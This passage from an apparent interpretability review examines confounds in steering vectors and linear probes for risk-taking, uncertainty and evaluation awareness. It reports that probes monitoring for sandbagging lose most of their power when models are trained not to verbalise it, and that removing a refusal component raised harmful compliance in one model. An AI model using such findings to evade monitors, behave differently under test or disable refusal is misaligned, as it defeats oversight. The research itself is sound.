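Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of subtraction on a different feature, risk-taking, in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They tested whether a direction that changes a model's self-reported appetite for risk also changes how much risk it takes. They extracted risk directions by nine methods in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families.

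Two tasks measured behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told how many of 32 cards carry a loss and chooses how many to turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it chooses how many times to pump a balloon that earns money with each pump but bursts at an unknown point. Two questionnaires collected self-reports, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks. The researchers added each direction to the middle layers, first with a positive sign and then with a negative one, and called the difference between the two outcomes the swing. They divided the swing by the standard deviation of the swings from eight random directions, and counted an effect only if the result exceeded 3.5.

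| Source of the direction | Methods | Median swing in behaviour | Median swing in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that never mention risk | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

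The directions from the model's own choices use the same approach as behavioural labels. One of them contrasts the top and bottom halves of a set of 32 card boards, ranked by how many cards the model expected to turn over. These directions hardly affected self-report, and the directions from descriptions of people hardly affected behaviour. Only the directions from task instructions affected both, so they looked like the best candidate for a general representation of risk-taking.

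However, the instructions confound risk with quantity. One tells the model to "Take maximum risks" and flip as many cards as possible, while its opposite asks for very few cards. A direction extracted from this contrast could represent large quantities rather than risk. In all four models, this direction was closer to a direction for flipping many cards than to the direction from the other set of risk instructions. In Llama, for example, its cosine was 0.45 with the many-cards direction and 0.38 with the other risk direction.

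#### The controls

Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve wording directions, each as a difference of means. None of the contrasts about quantity mentions risk, gain or loss.

| What varies | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity demanded in the task | "Always turn over many cards" or few cards; many pumps or few pumps | 2 |
| Quantity demanded elsewhere | "Always choose a large number" or a small one, before everyday questions | 1 |
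| Quantity reported | 47 books counted on a shelf, or 2 | 1 |
| Task vocabulary, same number | 12 cards from a deck, or 12 boxes from a crate | 1 |
| Bare numerals | 32, 31 and so on, or 0, 1 and so on, read in two places | 2 |
| Rating format | A statement to rate from 1 to 5, or ordinary prose | 1 |
| Agreement | The same statement rated 5 or rated 1, for four sets of statements | 4 |

They projected all twelve out of each steering vector and measured retention, the share of the vector's original effect on behaviour that remained. They used plain projection rather than LEACE because they were editing a single vector, not a whole distribution of activations. Retention was 32% for the directions from task instructions (95% interval 18% to 47%) and 74% for the directions from the model's own choices (69% to 80%).

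Most of the loss came from quantity. Removing only the quantity controls left the instruction directions with 43% of their effect, and removing only the numeral controls left 58%. Removing the rating format left 100%, and removing task vocabulary left 102%. The loss therefore depended on which controls were projected out.

The quantity directions also steer well by themselves. On the card task, a direction for turning over many cards produced a swing of 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the risk command it was meant to control for. On the balloon task, the swing was 1.5 for the direction for many pumps and 0.55 for the corresponding risk command. The control for task vocabulary, which holds the number fixed, had no more effect than a random direction. In these models, asking for large quantities changes the choices more than asking for risk does.

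The 32% comes from computing retention separately for each direction and model, and giving more weight to precise estimates. Dividing the average swing after projection by the average swing before it gives only 14%, because the vectors with the largest effects also lost the most. On the card task, for instance, the direct command kept 17% of its swing and the statements of intention kept 37%. The conclusion is the same with either method. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test with doses from half to eight times the standard one, and the remaining effect never exceeded the threshold set by random directions.

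#### Shortcut or part of the policy

The case for calling quantity a shortcut is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because in both tasks taking more risk means choosing a larger number. Even a model that interpreted the instruction perfectly would prepare to choose a larger number. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that quantity cues may express part of the intended policy. A task in which more risk means a smaller number would help to settle this, such as one where the model states how many cards to leave face down. A direction for risk should then lower the number, while a direction for large quantities should still raise it.

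High retention also doesn't show that the directions from the model's own choices represent risk-taking in general. On the other task, these directions had only 7% of the effect of a direction extracted from that task. The boards on which a model turns over many cards probably offer better odds or smaller losses, and none of the twelve controls covers those differences. A direction that represents favourable card boards would show high retention after this projection and fail to transfer to the balloon task, as these directions did.

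#### The same controls removed from the activations

When the researchers removed the twelve directions from the vectors, the three groups of directions that affect self-report kept 64% to 66% of their effect. Removing the twelve from the activations instead, at every layer and token, gave a median retention of −11% on self-report, so steering no longer worked.

The edit also shifted the answers of unsteered models. The removed directions include those for numerals and for agreeing with a statement, which a model may well need to give a rating from 1 to 5. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that steering affects answers through this part of activation space. They treat the second figure as weaker evidence about what the steering directions contain, although taken alone it would suggest that these directions consist entirely of surface features.

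### Random and placebo directions

Any projection removes some information from the activations, so a loss of effect needs a comparison. Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve random directions, the same number as the real ones. Steering of self-report kept 99% of its effect, compared with the −11% above, so the collapse was not simply due to losing twelve dimensions. They give retention figures for random directions only for self-report, not for behaviour.

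Removing random directions is a weak control for an edited vector because it barely changes the vector. Twelve random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions contain on average $12/4096$, or 0.3%, of a vector's squared length. Removing real wording directions takes out much more. Kocielnik and colleagues report that removing 5% of the length of an instruction direction reduced its effect on behaviour by 59%.

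A better comparison would match the amount removed. The vector lost 5% of its length, so its cosine with the removed subspace was about 0.31. If effects add linearly, removing an otherwise random direction with the same overlap would reduce the effect by about $0.31^2$, or 10%. The actual reduction was six times as large. Per unit of length, the removed part steered behaviour about four times as strongly as the rest of the vector. This is stronger evidence that quantity drives the effect than the rank-matched comparison provides.

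Random vectors also differ from extracted ones because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) use a stricter kind of random vector, which they call random-difference directions. They draw 30 random pairs of activations from ordinary web text, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and average the differences. The calculation is the same as for a difference of means, but the pairs share no concept. They use these directions to study how sensitive models are to small changes in activations, but a projection study could use them too.

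A placebo direction is an even stricter control. It comes from a real, consistent contrast that should be unrelated to the outcome. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used one to study jealousy. They extracted directions for two suspected causes, another person's superiority and how much the area of competition matters to the narrator. Their placebo direction contrasted stories set on a Tuesday with stories set on a Thursday. Each direction started from 200 pairs of short stories, and the study covered eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

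Shou and Guan also projected the factors out of one another. If $P_t$ projects onto the space spanned by all the factors except $t$, including the placebo, the purified direction is

$$z_t = (I - P_t)\,\hat{v}_t, \qquad \hat{z}_t = \frac{z_t}{\|z_t\|}$$

They then used the purified directions to predict how far each new story lay along the jealousy direction. Superiority and relevance had large positive weights, and the weekday had a weight close to zero. Steering with the two real factors changed the models' jealousy ratings as expected, while steering equally strongly with the weekday had little effect.

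The weekday placebo shows that the procedure doesn't produce an effect from every contrast. It is weak evidence about confounds, though, because changing the weekday doesn't alter a story's tone or outcome as the other contrasts do. In one published pair for superiority, a rival singer amazes the audience in one version and forgets the words in the other, so the stories differ in success, mood and embarrassment as well as in who did better.

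A useful placebo for the uncertainty direction would therefore share the suspected confound. It could be extracted from pairs that include a hedge about something irrelevant, or omit a detail that the question doesn't need. If steering with it made a model abstain as often as steering with the uncertainty direction did, the wording would be enough to explain the effect.

### What projection does to a clean direction

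Subtraction can also remove part of the target feature. Suppose an extracted direction is exactly the true uncertainty direction $e_u$, with no contamination, and that the true hedge direction $\hat{w}$ has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Projecting out hedging gives

$$v' = e_u - 0.6\,\hat{w}, \qquad v' \cdot e_u = 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

Projection leaves only 64% of the direction's component along uncertainty. If steering strength is proportional to that component, the effect will fall by 36% even though the original direction contained no confound. A weaker effect after projection therefore doesn't prove that the original direction was confounded.

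The expected loss from overlap provides a baseline. If the cosine between the hedging and uncertainty directions is $c$, a clean uncertainty direction retains $1 - c^2$ of its component along uncertainty after projection, or 64% when $c = 0.6$. If the extracted vector is instead contaminated and equals $e_u + 1.6\,\hat{w}$, that component falls from 1.96 to 0.64, so it retains only 33%. Projection leaves the same remainder in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by comparing the remainder with the original vector. A crossed design can provide an estimate of $c$ because it measures the effects of hedging and uncertainty separately.

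Scaling the remainder back to length 1, as Shou and Guan do, changes the baseline. The clean direction in the example then retains 80% instead of 64%. Researchers should report whether they rescale, because the choice affects how damaging the same projection appears.

Rescaling also amplifies noise when the two directions nearly coincide. The table uses the earlier noise model with 4,096 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 5,000 prompts per set. It assumes that the researcher knows the hedge direction exactly.

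| Cosine between uncertainty and hedging | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component along uncertainty that remains | 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Length of the remainder | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Cosine of the noisy remainder to the noise-free one | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

At a cosine of 0.95, rescaling multiplies the remainder, which is mostly noise, by 3.2. Steering with the rescaled vector could fail or have strange effects, and neither result would be much evidence about uncertainty.

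Overlap can also come from the prompts used to extract the wording direction. If a researcher contrasts hedged and plain sentences from ordinary text, the hedged ones will usually be about less certain things. The "hedge" direction then includes a component for uncertainty, and projecting out that direction removes uncertainty information even if the model represents hedging and uncertainty along perpendicular directions.

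Studies of concept erasure have found this problem. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tested removal methods on a language model trained on data in which the unwanted property never varied. The model had no reason to use that property, so removing it should not have affected accuracy. But with existing methods, accuracy fell as the correlation between the property and the main task rose in the data used for removal. In a similar test on photographs of faces, methods meant to remove glasses also changed pixels related to smiling. The paper proposes estimating the directions for both features together, so that neither direction captures part of the other feature.

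*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) makes avoiding this damage the key criterion. Some of the unwanted property may remain, but removal should not destroy correlated features that the main task needs. By this criterion, an edit that leaves some hedging behind would be better than one that removes all of it along with a third of the uncertainty.

### Confounds missing from the list

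Projection removes only the directions that a researcher thought to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues reply that their controls are necessarily incomplete, but that any shortcut they missed would make the retained effect look too large. The true effect of the task instructions would then be even smaller than 32%, which would strengthen their conclusion. This is a good answer to the problem of missing controls, but it doesn't address over-removal, which makes the retained effect look too small. It also doesn't help a researcher show that a direction is free of confounds.

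Some methods try to remove confounds without listing them. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of directions from a dictionary (131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B). Only a few of these directions are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable features.

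The method averages the strength of each entry within each of the two sets of prompts, keeps the entries whose averages differ most (1,000 to 10,000 of them for Llama) and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the activations and extracts the direction from them. With the best number of entries, the difference of means steered Llama better on five of six behaviours, by 4 to 10 percentage points. It did slightly worse on refusal at every setting. Each test had only 50 prompts, so a gain of 4 points is a difference of two prompts.

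Even a larger improvement would not show that the method removes confounds. The method reduces noise, but it keeps whatever differs most between the two sets, including consistent differences in wording. In the worked example, hedges differ by 1.6 and uncertainty by 1, so it would remove hedges last. It also adds back the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, along with any confounds in that part.

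In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores on these directions, so the researchers collected emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained half of the variance in the model's activations on them, and projected those components out of the emotion directions.

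This subtraction removes common variation in topic and style without anyone having to name it. It smoothed some fluctuations from token to token, but the main findings also held with the original vectors. The researchers still expect some confounds from the story dataset to remain. A matched test gives better evidence that the vectors follow meaning. It changed only a number in a message about how much Tylenol the user had taken, and the emotion scores changed with the danger of the dose.

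The neutral-text method would be riskier for uncertainty than for emotion. A researcher can find transcripts with little emotion in them, but ordinary text varies in how certain it is. If uncertainty contributes to the main components of that text, projecting them out would remove some of the uncertainty direction as well. The neutral text would need to be about equally certain throughout, such as a list of well-known facts stated plainly.

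A more selective approach identifies the components of the extracted vector. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* pairs each positive activation with a similar negative one, subtracts one from the other, and trains a small sparse autoencoder with 16 directions on the differences. The researchers steer a model with each direction and have a language model describe how the answers change, so they can decide which components to project out.

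They tried this on a vector meant to represent unsafe content, extracted by contrasting unsafe responses with safe ones. The vector contained components for refusing requests or calling them illegal, which worked against the intended effect. Removing one such component from the vector in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B raised a score for compliance with harmful requests from 0.057 to 0.352. In a later layer of Llama 3.1 8B, removal made almost no difference. The Qwen result shows that an extracted vector can contain a component that opposes its intended effect, and a researcher would be unlikely to include such a component in a list of wording controls.

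The same search on an uncertainty vector might find components for negation, missing numbers or hedging. A language model could describe these components, but the researcher would have to decide which ones are confounds. For hedging, the decision depends on whether words of doubt count as part of uncertainty.

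## The view that contrasts mostly capture wording and format

Matching, behavioural labels and subtraction all assume that a contrast still contains the target feature after the researcher has controlled for confounds. Sceptics argue that a contrast instead captures whatever separates the two sets most easily, which is usually a surface property such as a layout or a stock phrase. A layout can appear in every prompt of one set and in none of the other, and it affects many tokens, so its effect on the difference of means can outweigh that of a small difference in meaning.

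On this view, whoever names a direction has to show that the name is accurate. For example, someone who calls a vector "the uncertainty direction" has to show that it isn't a direction for hedges, missing digits or question marks. Researchers can't rule out every possible confound, so it is reasonable to require them to rule out only those that demonstrably differ between the contrasted sets and could have produced the result.

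### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what the activations encode. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random tags.

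| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

If the labels are confounded, a probe can have high selectivity without detecting the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode that property. Suppose again that 90% of uncertain prompts and 10% of certain ones contain a hedge, and that a probe detects only hedges. It classifies 90% of the prompts correctly, but only about 50% if the researcher assigns the labels at random, because random labels are unrelated to hedging as well as to uncertainty. Its selectivity is therefore 40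 points.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random task. In Hewitt and Liang's version, a word has the same random tag wherever it appears, so any activation that identifies the word also helps to predict the tag. The paper's own probe reached 74% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test gave the opposite result.

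A control task is more useful here if it preserves the suspected confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas probed activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning. Activations from earlier positions led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

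In an uncertainty study, researchers could shuffle the labels separately among hedged and among plain prompts. The probe that detects only hedges would still match 90% of the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

### Planted features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, planted irrelevant features in prompts to see whether extraction methods would pick them up. Their main target was contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find what a model knows without using labels. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe $p$ to treat the two as opposite claims. For a pair $(x^+, x^-)$, the loss is

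$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two outputs sum to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, can satisfy both conditions, although the method was introduced with the expectation that few features other than knowledge would. If $h$ is 1 when the question has the property and 0 otherwise, then setting $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero. The loss therefore can't distinguish knowledge from any other yes-or-no property of the question.

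The experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at predicting the review's sentiment fell to 50%. Clustering and the first principal component predicted the random word instead, as did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points.

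In another test, each prompt said that "Alice" thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random, and the methods predicted that opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes could have detected only whether the two sentiment words in the prompt were the same, rather than the opinion itself.

Both prompts in a pair ended with the same random word, so under the additive model its effect should mostly cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. But the principal component of the differences still captured which word was used. This suggests that the last word changed the effect of switching "positive" to "negative", and matching the prompts doesn't remove that interaction.

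These experiments only partly support the view that contrasts mostly capture wording and format, because most studies of uncertainty use labels. A word added at random is equally common in both labelled sets, so it cancels out of the difference of means. A classifier trained on the true labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Labelled contrasts can still be confounded by properties that correlate with the labels, such as hedges.

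For example, Yu and colleagues averaged the correct-minus-wrong differences within two groups of 80 answer pairs. The model gave the correct answer a higher probability in one group and the wrong answer a higher probability in the other. In a plane fitted to both groups, the two averages pointed in opposing directions. The labels meant the same thing in both groups, so within that plane the vector followed the model's preference more than correctness.

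### Evaluation awareness and prompt format

The most direct evidence for the sceptical view comes from work on whether models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real requests to chatbots. Benchmarks have rigid formats, such as a question with four lettered options, but chat requests rarely do.

Viliana Devbunova separated a prompt's purpose from its format in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026). She assembled four sets of prompts, one for each combination of purpose and format, and tested linear probes on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B. She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, and a second probe on all four sets. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

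| Purpose | Format | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | The MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | First lines of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Use | Casual | First messages from ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Use | Benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

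Devbunova also controlled for length. The median benchmark question had 248 characters, and the median user message had 113. She sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of user messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each set.

DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer when it rewrote a message. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations with these answers included, and 94% to 95% once they were removed. The leaked answers had therefore masked part of the effect of format.

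The standard probe's output followed the format in all four sets, and the results were similar at every layer reported. Formal language doesn't explain this, because the probe classified almost no user messages as evaluations when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but kept their free form. These findings are strong evidence that the usual contrast mostly yields a direction for benchmark format.

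This result is weaker evidence that the model has no representation of being tested. Devbunova's labels record where each prompt came from, but Llama receives only the text, which can suggest a different origin. A user's message rewritten as a question with four lettered options looks like a test, so a model that had correctly learned what tests look like might also classify it as one.

### What the repaired probe learned

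Training on all four sets removed most of the false alarms on reformatted user messages. The activations therefore contain some information that separates the two classes regardless of format, and a linear probe can use it. Devbunova concludes that the probe has learned the underlying concept. But purpose still coincides with source in her data, because all the prompts labelled as ordinary use come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do.

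A probe could therefore succeed by recognising what people typically ask a chatbot about. This wouldn't show up in the test results, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, in an 80/20 split. The probe could also use DeepSeek-V3's writing style, since that model wrote all the reformatted user messages but none of the benchmark questions. Length is another possible cue, because the MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts. Only the two original sets were matched for length.

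The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because the first line of a casual dialogue, without the question that follows it, may contain no sign of a test. A probe that classifies every such line as an evaluation has probably learned to recognise the MuTual dataset.

New datasets provide a better test. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. These prompts may resemble real misuse so closely that the model doesn't represent them as tests, although Devbunova cites earlier work in which probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks. The result is more consistent with probes that recognise particular datasets than with probes that recognise evaluation in general.

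To test properly whether a direction captures more than wording and format, a researcher would train on some benchmarks and chat collections, test on entirely separate ones, and have the same model rewrite both the benchmark and chat prompts. An uncertainty study needs the same precautions if its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different datasets.

### Removing the textual evidence

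Another way to test the sceptical view is to remove text that reveals the answer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at ICML 2026, did this for probes that monitor models for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. The text these probes process often includes either a system prompt that asks for the behaviour or reasoning that describes it. Filtering out this evidence lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

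The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. The table compares probes on these models with probes on unfiltered text.

| Behaviour | AUROC, unfiltered text | AUROC, behaviour never put into words |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The probe keeps almost none of its advantage over guessing for sandbagging, and about a third of it for bias. This comparison is confounded, however, because the silent models also had extra training that may have changed how they represent the behaviour. The filtering results are less affected by this problem. They are also relevant to uncertainty directions extracted after a model has reasoned, since that reasoning may contain many words such as "perhaps".

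*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words caused a still larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper attributes this to the probes' reliance on vocabulary, which is plausible, but a probe left with no information would score 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probes usually ranked malicious requests below harmless ones, so the edited prompts still differed systematically. The deletions may have introduced a new confound, for example by leaving one class with more damaged sentences. The study also includes a safer test, in which malicious and harmless prompts share the same vocabulary. Standard probes had weaknesses on this test too, and training on pairs improved them substantially in a small pilot.

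### The choice of comparison prompts

A direction depends on which activations the researcher subtracts, even when the target prompts stay fixed. Studies of introspection in language models, for example, add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) computes its vectors from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracts the average activation for other words. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

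Other studies extract directions differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) keeps the prompt and subtracts the average over 100 common nouns. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the prompt "Here is a word:", averages over the word's tokens and subtracts the average over 99 baseline words.

Let $h_c$ be the activation for concept $c$, and let $m_B$ be the average over a set $B$ of comparison words. The concept vector is $v_c = h_c - m_B$. Replacing $B$ with another set $B'$ changes it by

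$$v_c' - v_c = m_B - m_{B'}$$

The change doesn't depend on $c$, so a new comparison set moves every concept vector by the same amount in the same direction.

Suppose the activation for "justice" has a component of 1 for its specific meaning and a perpendicular component of 1 for being abstract. If the comparison words are all concrete nouns, the vector is $(1, 1)$, and its cosine with the specific meaning is 0.71. If they are equally abstract nouns, the vector is $(1, 0)$ and the cosine is 1.

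Figures from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggest that its baseline is reasonable. Its concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B had an average cosine of 0.032 with one another, so a component they all share can account for only about 3% of their squared length. A baseline of 100 different common nouns would probably give similar vectors. But the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times what random vectors of the same dimension would give, which means that many of the concept vectors overlap. A vector for one word may contain much that also applies to related words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one.

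The same equation applies to an uncertainty direction. If the comparison prompts are all short factual statements, the vector partly represents not being a short factual statement. One check is to keep the uncertain prompts, replace the comparison prompts with another kind, and measure how much the direction changes.

### When two features always change together

The sceptics' most general argument is that the right direction may not be identifiable, meaning that the data couldn't determine it even in principle. Suppose every uncertain prompt has a hedge and no certain prompt does. In one model, uncertainty moves activations along $(1, 0)$ and hedging moves them along $(0, 1)$. In another model, the directions are swapped. Both models place certain prompts at $(0, 0)$ and uncertain prompts at $(1, 1)$. Any extractor receives the same activations and labels from both, so it must return the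 same vector, and that vector can't be the uncertainty direction in both models.

A few prompts that break the pattern make it possible to separate the effects of uncertainty and hedging, but less precisely than a balanced design would. Let $q$ be the share of these exceptions in each set, meaning uncertain prompts without a hedge and certain prompts with one. If the two effects add, $N$ prompts per set give the same precision as $4Nq(1-q)$ prompts per set from a balanced design. The table shows how many prompts match the precision of 500 balanced ones.

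| Share of exceptions | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts needed per set | 500 | 1,389 | 12,626 | 125,125 | No number is enough |

The researcher also needs labels for hedging here, to know which prompts are the exceptions. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* when separation is possible without labels. Their method takes pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three concepts and share two. It subtracts one text's activation from the other's and learns to rebuild each difference from as few directions as possible.

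Joshi and colleagues prove that this recovers the direction of each changing concept, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

- The model represents the concepts linearly.
- The directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- The changes in the data are varied enough to span every combination of those concepts.
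- For any two changing concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other fixed, and this holds both ways round.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, although a weaker technical condition is also enough.

The fourth condition matters most for uncertainty. The data must include some pairs that differ in hedging but not uncertainty, and others that differ in uncertainty but not hedging. The two may still be strongly correlated overall. The condition on sizes is also hard to meet, because a hedge is often either present or absent.

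Joshi and colleagues scored how well the learned directions matched known concepts in Gemma-2-2B, with 1 as a perfect match. On a word dataset with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, a linear probe trained on labels scored 0.77, and a standard sparse autoencoder scored 0.58. Each pair in that dataset changed only one concept, so the data met the simplest form of the fourth condition.

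On four datasets of natural text, the labelled probe scored higher than the new method, for example 0.90 against 0.62 on refusal. But the score measures agreement with the labels, and a probe can also score well by learning a confound that correlates with them, so these results don't show which directions were less confounded. The new method also returns its directions without names, so someone still has to decide which one represents uncertainty.

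Steering has a separate identifiability problem, even with perfect prompts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) analyses small changes to an activation, whose effect on the output is approximately a matrix $J$ times the change. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then the steering vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which one the model uses. In the paper's experiments, pairs of vectors with cosine similarities as low as −0.54 produced similar outputs. However, two vectors that both steer weakly would also produce similar outputs.

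### Do matched evaluation prompts avoid the problem?

An obvious way to address Devbunova's criticism is to use matched prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) extracts its direction from 16 pairs, one of which contrasts "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, so they cannot differ in benchmark layout or in the source of the question.

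At the best layer of each of six open models, the direction separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user messages in WildChat with an AUROC above 0.7. Adding it to the activations also made some models talk more about being tested. Qwen3-8B's average score for such talk rose by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The pairs avoid the confound that Devbunova found, but they all still contrast language about testing with language about ordinary use. The direction could therefore represent the mention of an evaluator rather than an actual test. For example, a student who asks a chatbot about an exam mentions testing without testing the chatbot. This confound is a serious possibility because Noël found that only about 27% of the variance in such directions is common to all framings.

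Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test prompts, drawn from benchmarks and chats, differ in topic, style and length. Matching the 16 pairs can keep these features from influencing the extraction, but they can still affect the scores of new prompts. A score is the projection of the whole activation onto the extracted direction, so format contributes to it whenever the format direction isn't perpendicular to the extracted one.

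Suppose the extracted direction exactly matches the model's direction for being tested, but has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for benchmark format. If the two test sets differ only in format, by 5 units along the format direction, their average scores differ by 1.5. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC is 0.70, even though the model represents no difference in whether it is being tested. Some overlap between the two directions is likely, since text laid out like a test often mentions tests.

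The random-direction control doesn't address this. Random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer, but their average has to be about 0.5 because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The study also reports that their scores varied little, which is informative but rules out only chance as an explanation for the extracted direction's score.

One result is hard to reconcile with a general direction for evaluation. In Nemotron, the largest of the six models, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK in the middle and late layers. Chance is 0.5, so the difference in scores was reversed from the two other benchmarks, which the researchers had used to set the decision threshold. A direction for evaluation should not reverse, because all three benchmarks are evaluations, but differences in topic and style easily can. However, MASK asks models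 to play roles such as a supermarket manager answering a customer, and Nemotron may not have recognized those prompts as tests.

The scores also failed to predict which MASK prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for random directions. At least 93.9% of the responses contained no such mention, so there was little variation to predict.

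Applying this direction to Devbunova's prompts would be a more direct test. If the direction doesn't depend on format, ShareGPT messages should score about the same before and after DeepSeek-V3 turns them into benchmark questions. A higher score after rewriting would be ambiguous, because the model might reasonably infer from the layout that it is being tested. The researcher could add a sentence to both versions saying that a real user sent the message. If the rewritten version still scored higher, format would be the more likely explanation.

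## Are words of doubt a confound or part of uncertainty?

Whether to remove a hedging component from an extracted vector depends on whether the researcher wants to study the model's uncertainty about its answer or the doubt it expresses.

### One projection, two targets

The earlier worked example gave a vector of $(1, 1.6, 0.6)$ along uncertainty, hedge words and length. Projecting out hedging leaves $(1, 0, 0.6)$.

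| Target | Cosine with the target before projection | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's uncertainty about its answer | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Expressed doubt | 0.81 | 0 |

Projecting out words of doubt corrects a direction or destroys it, depending on what the direction is meant to represent. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (2025), for example, studies words of doubt. Its prompts offer two words to fill a gap in a sentence, such as "must" and "might", so projecting out a direction for modal verbs would remove the feature under study. The more likely confound is the answer letter, because the published examples list the certain word as option A and end with the chosen letter.

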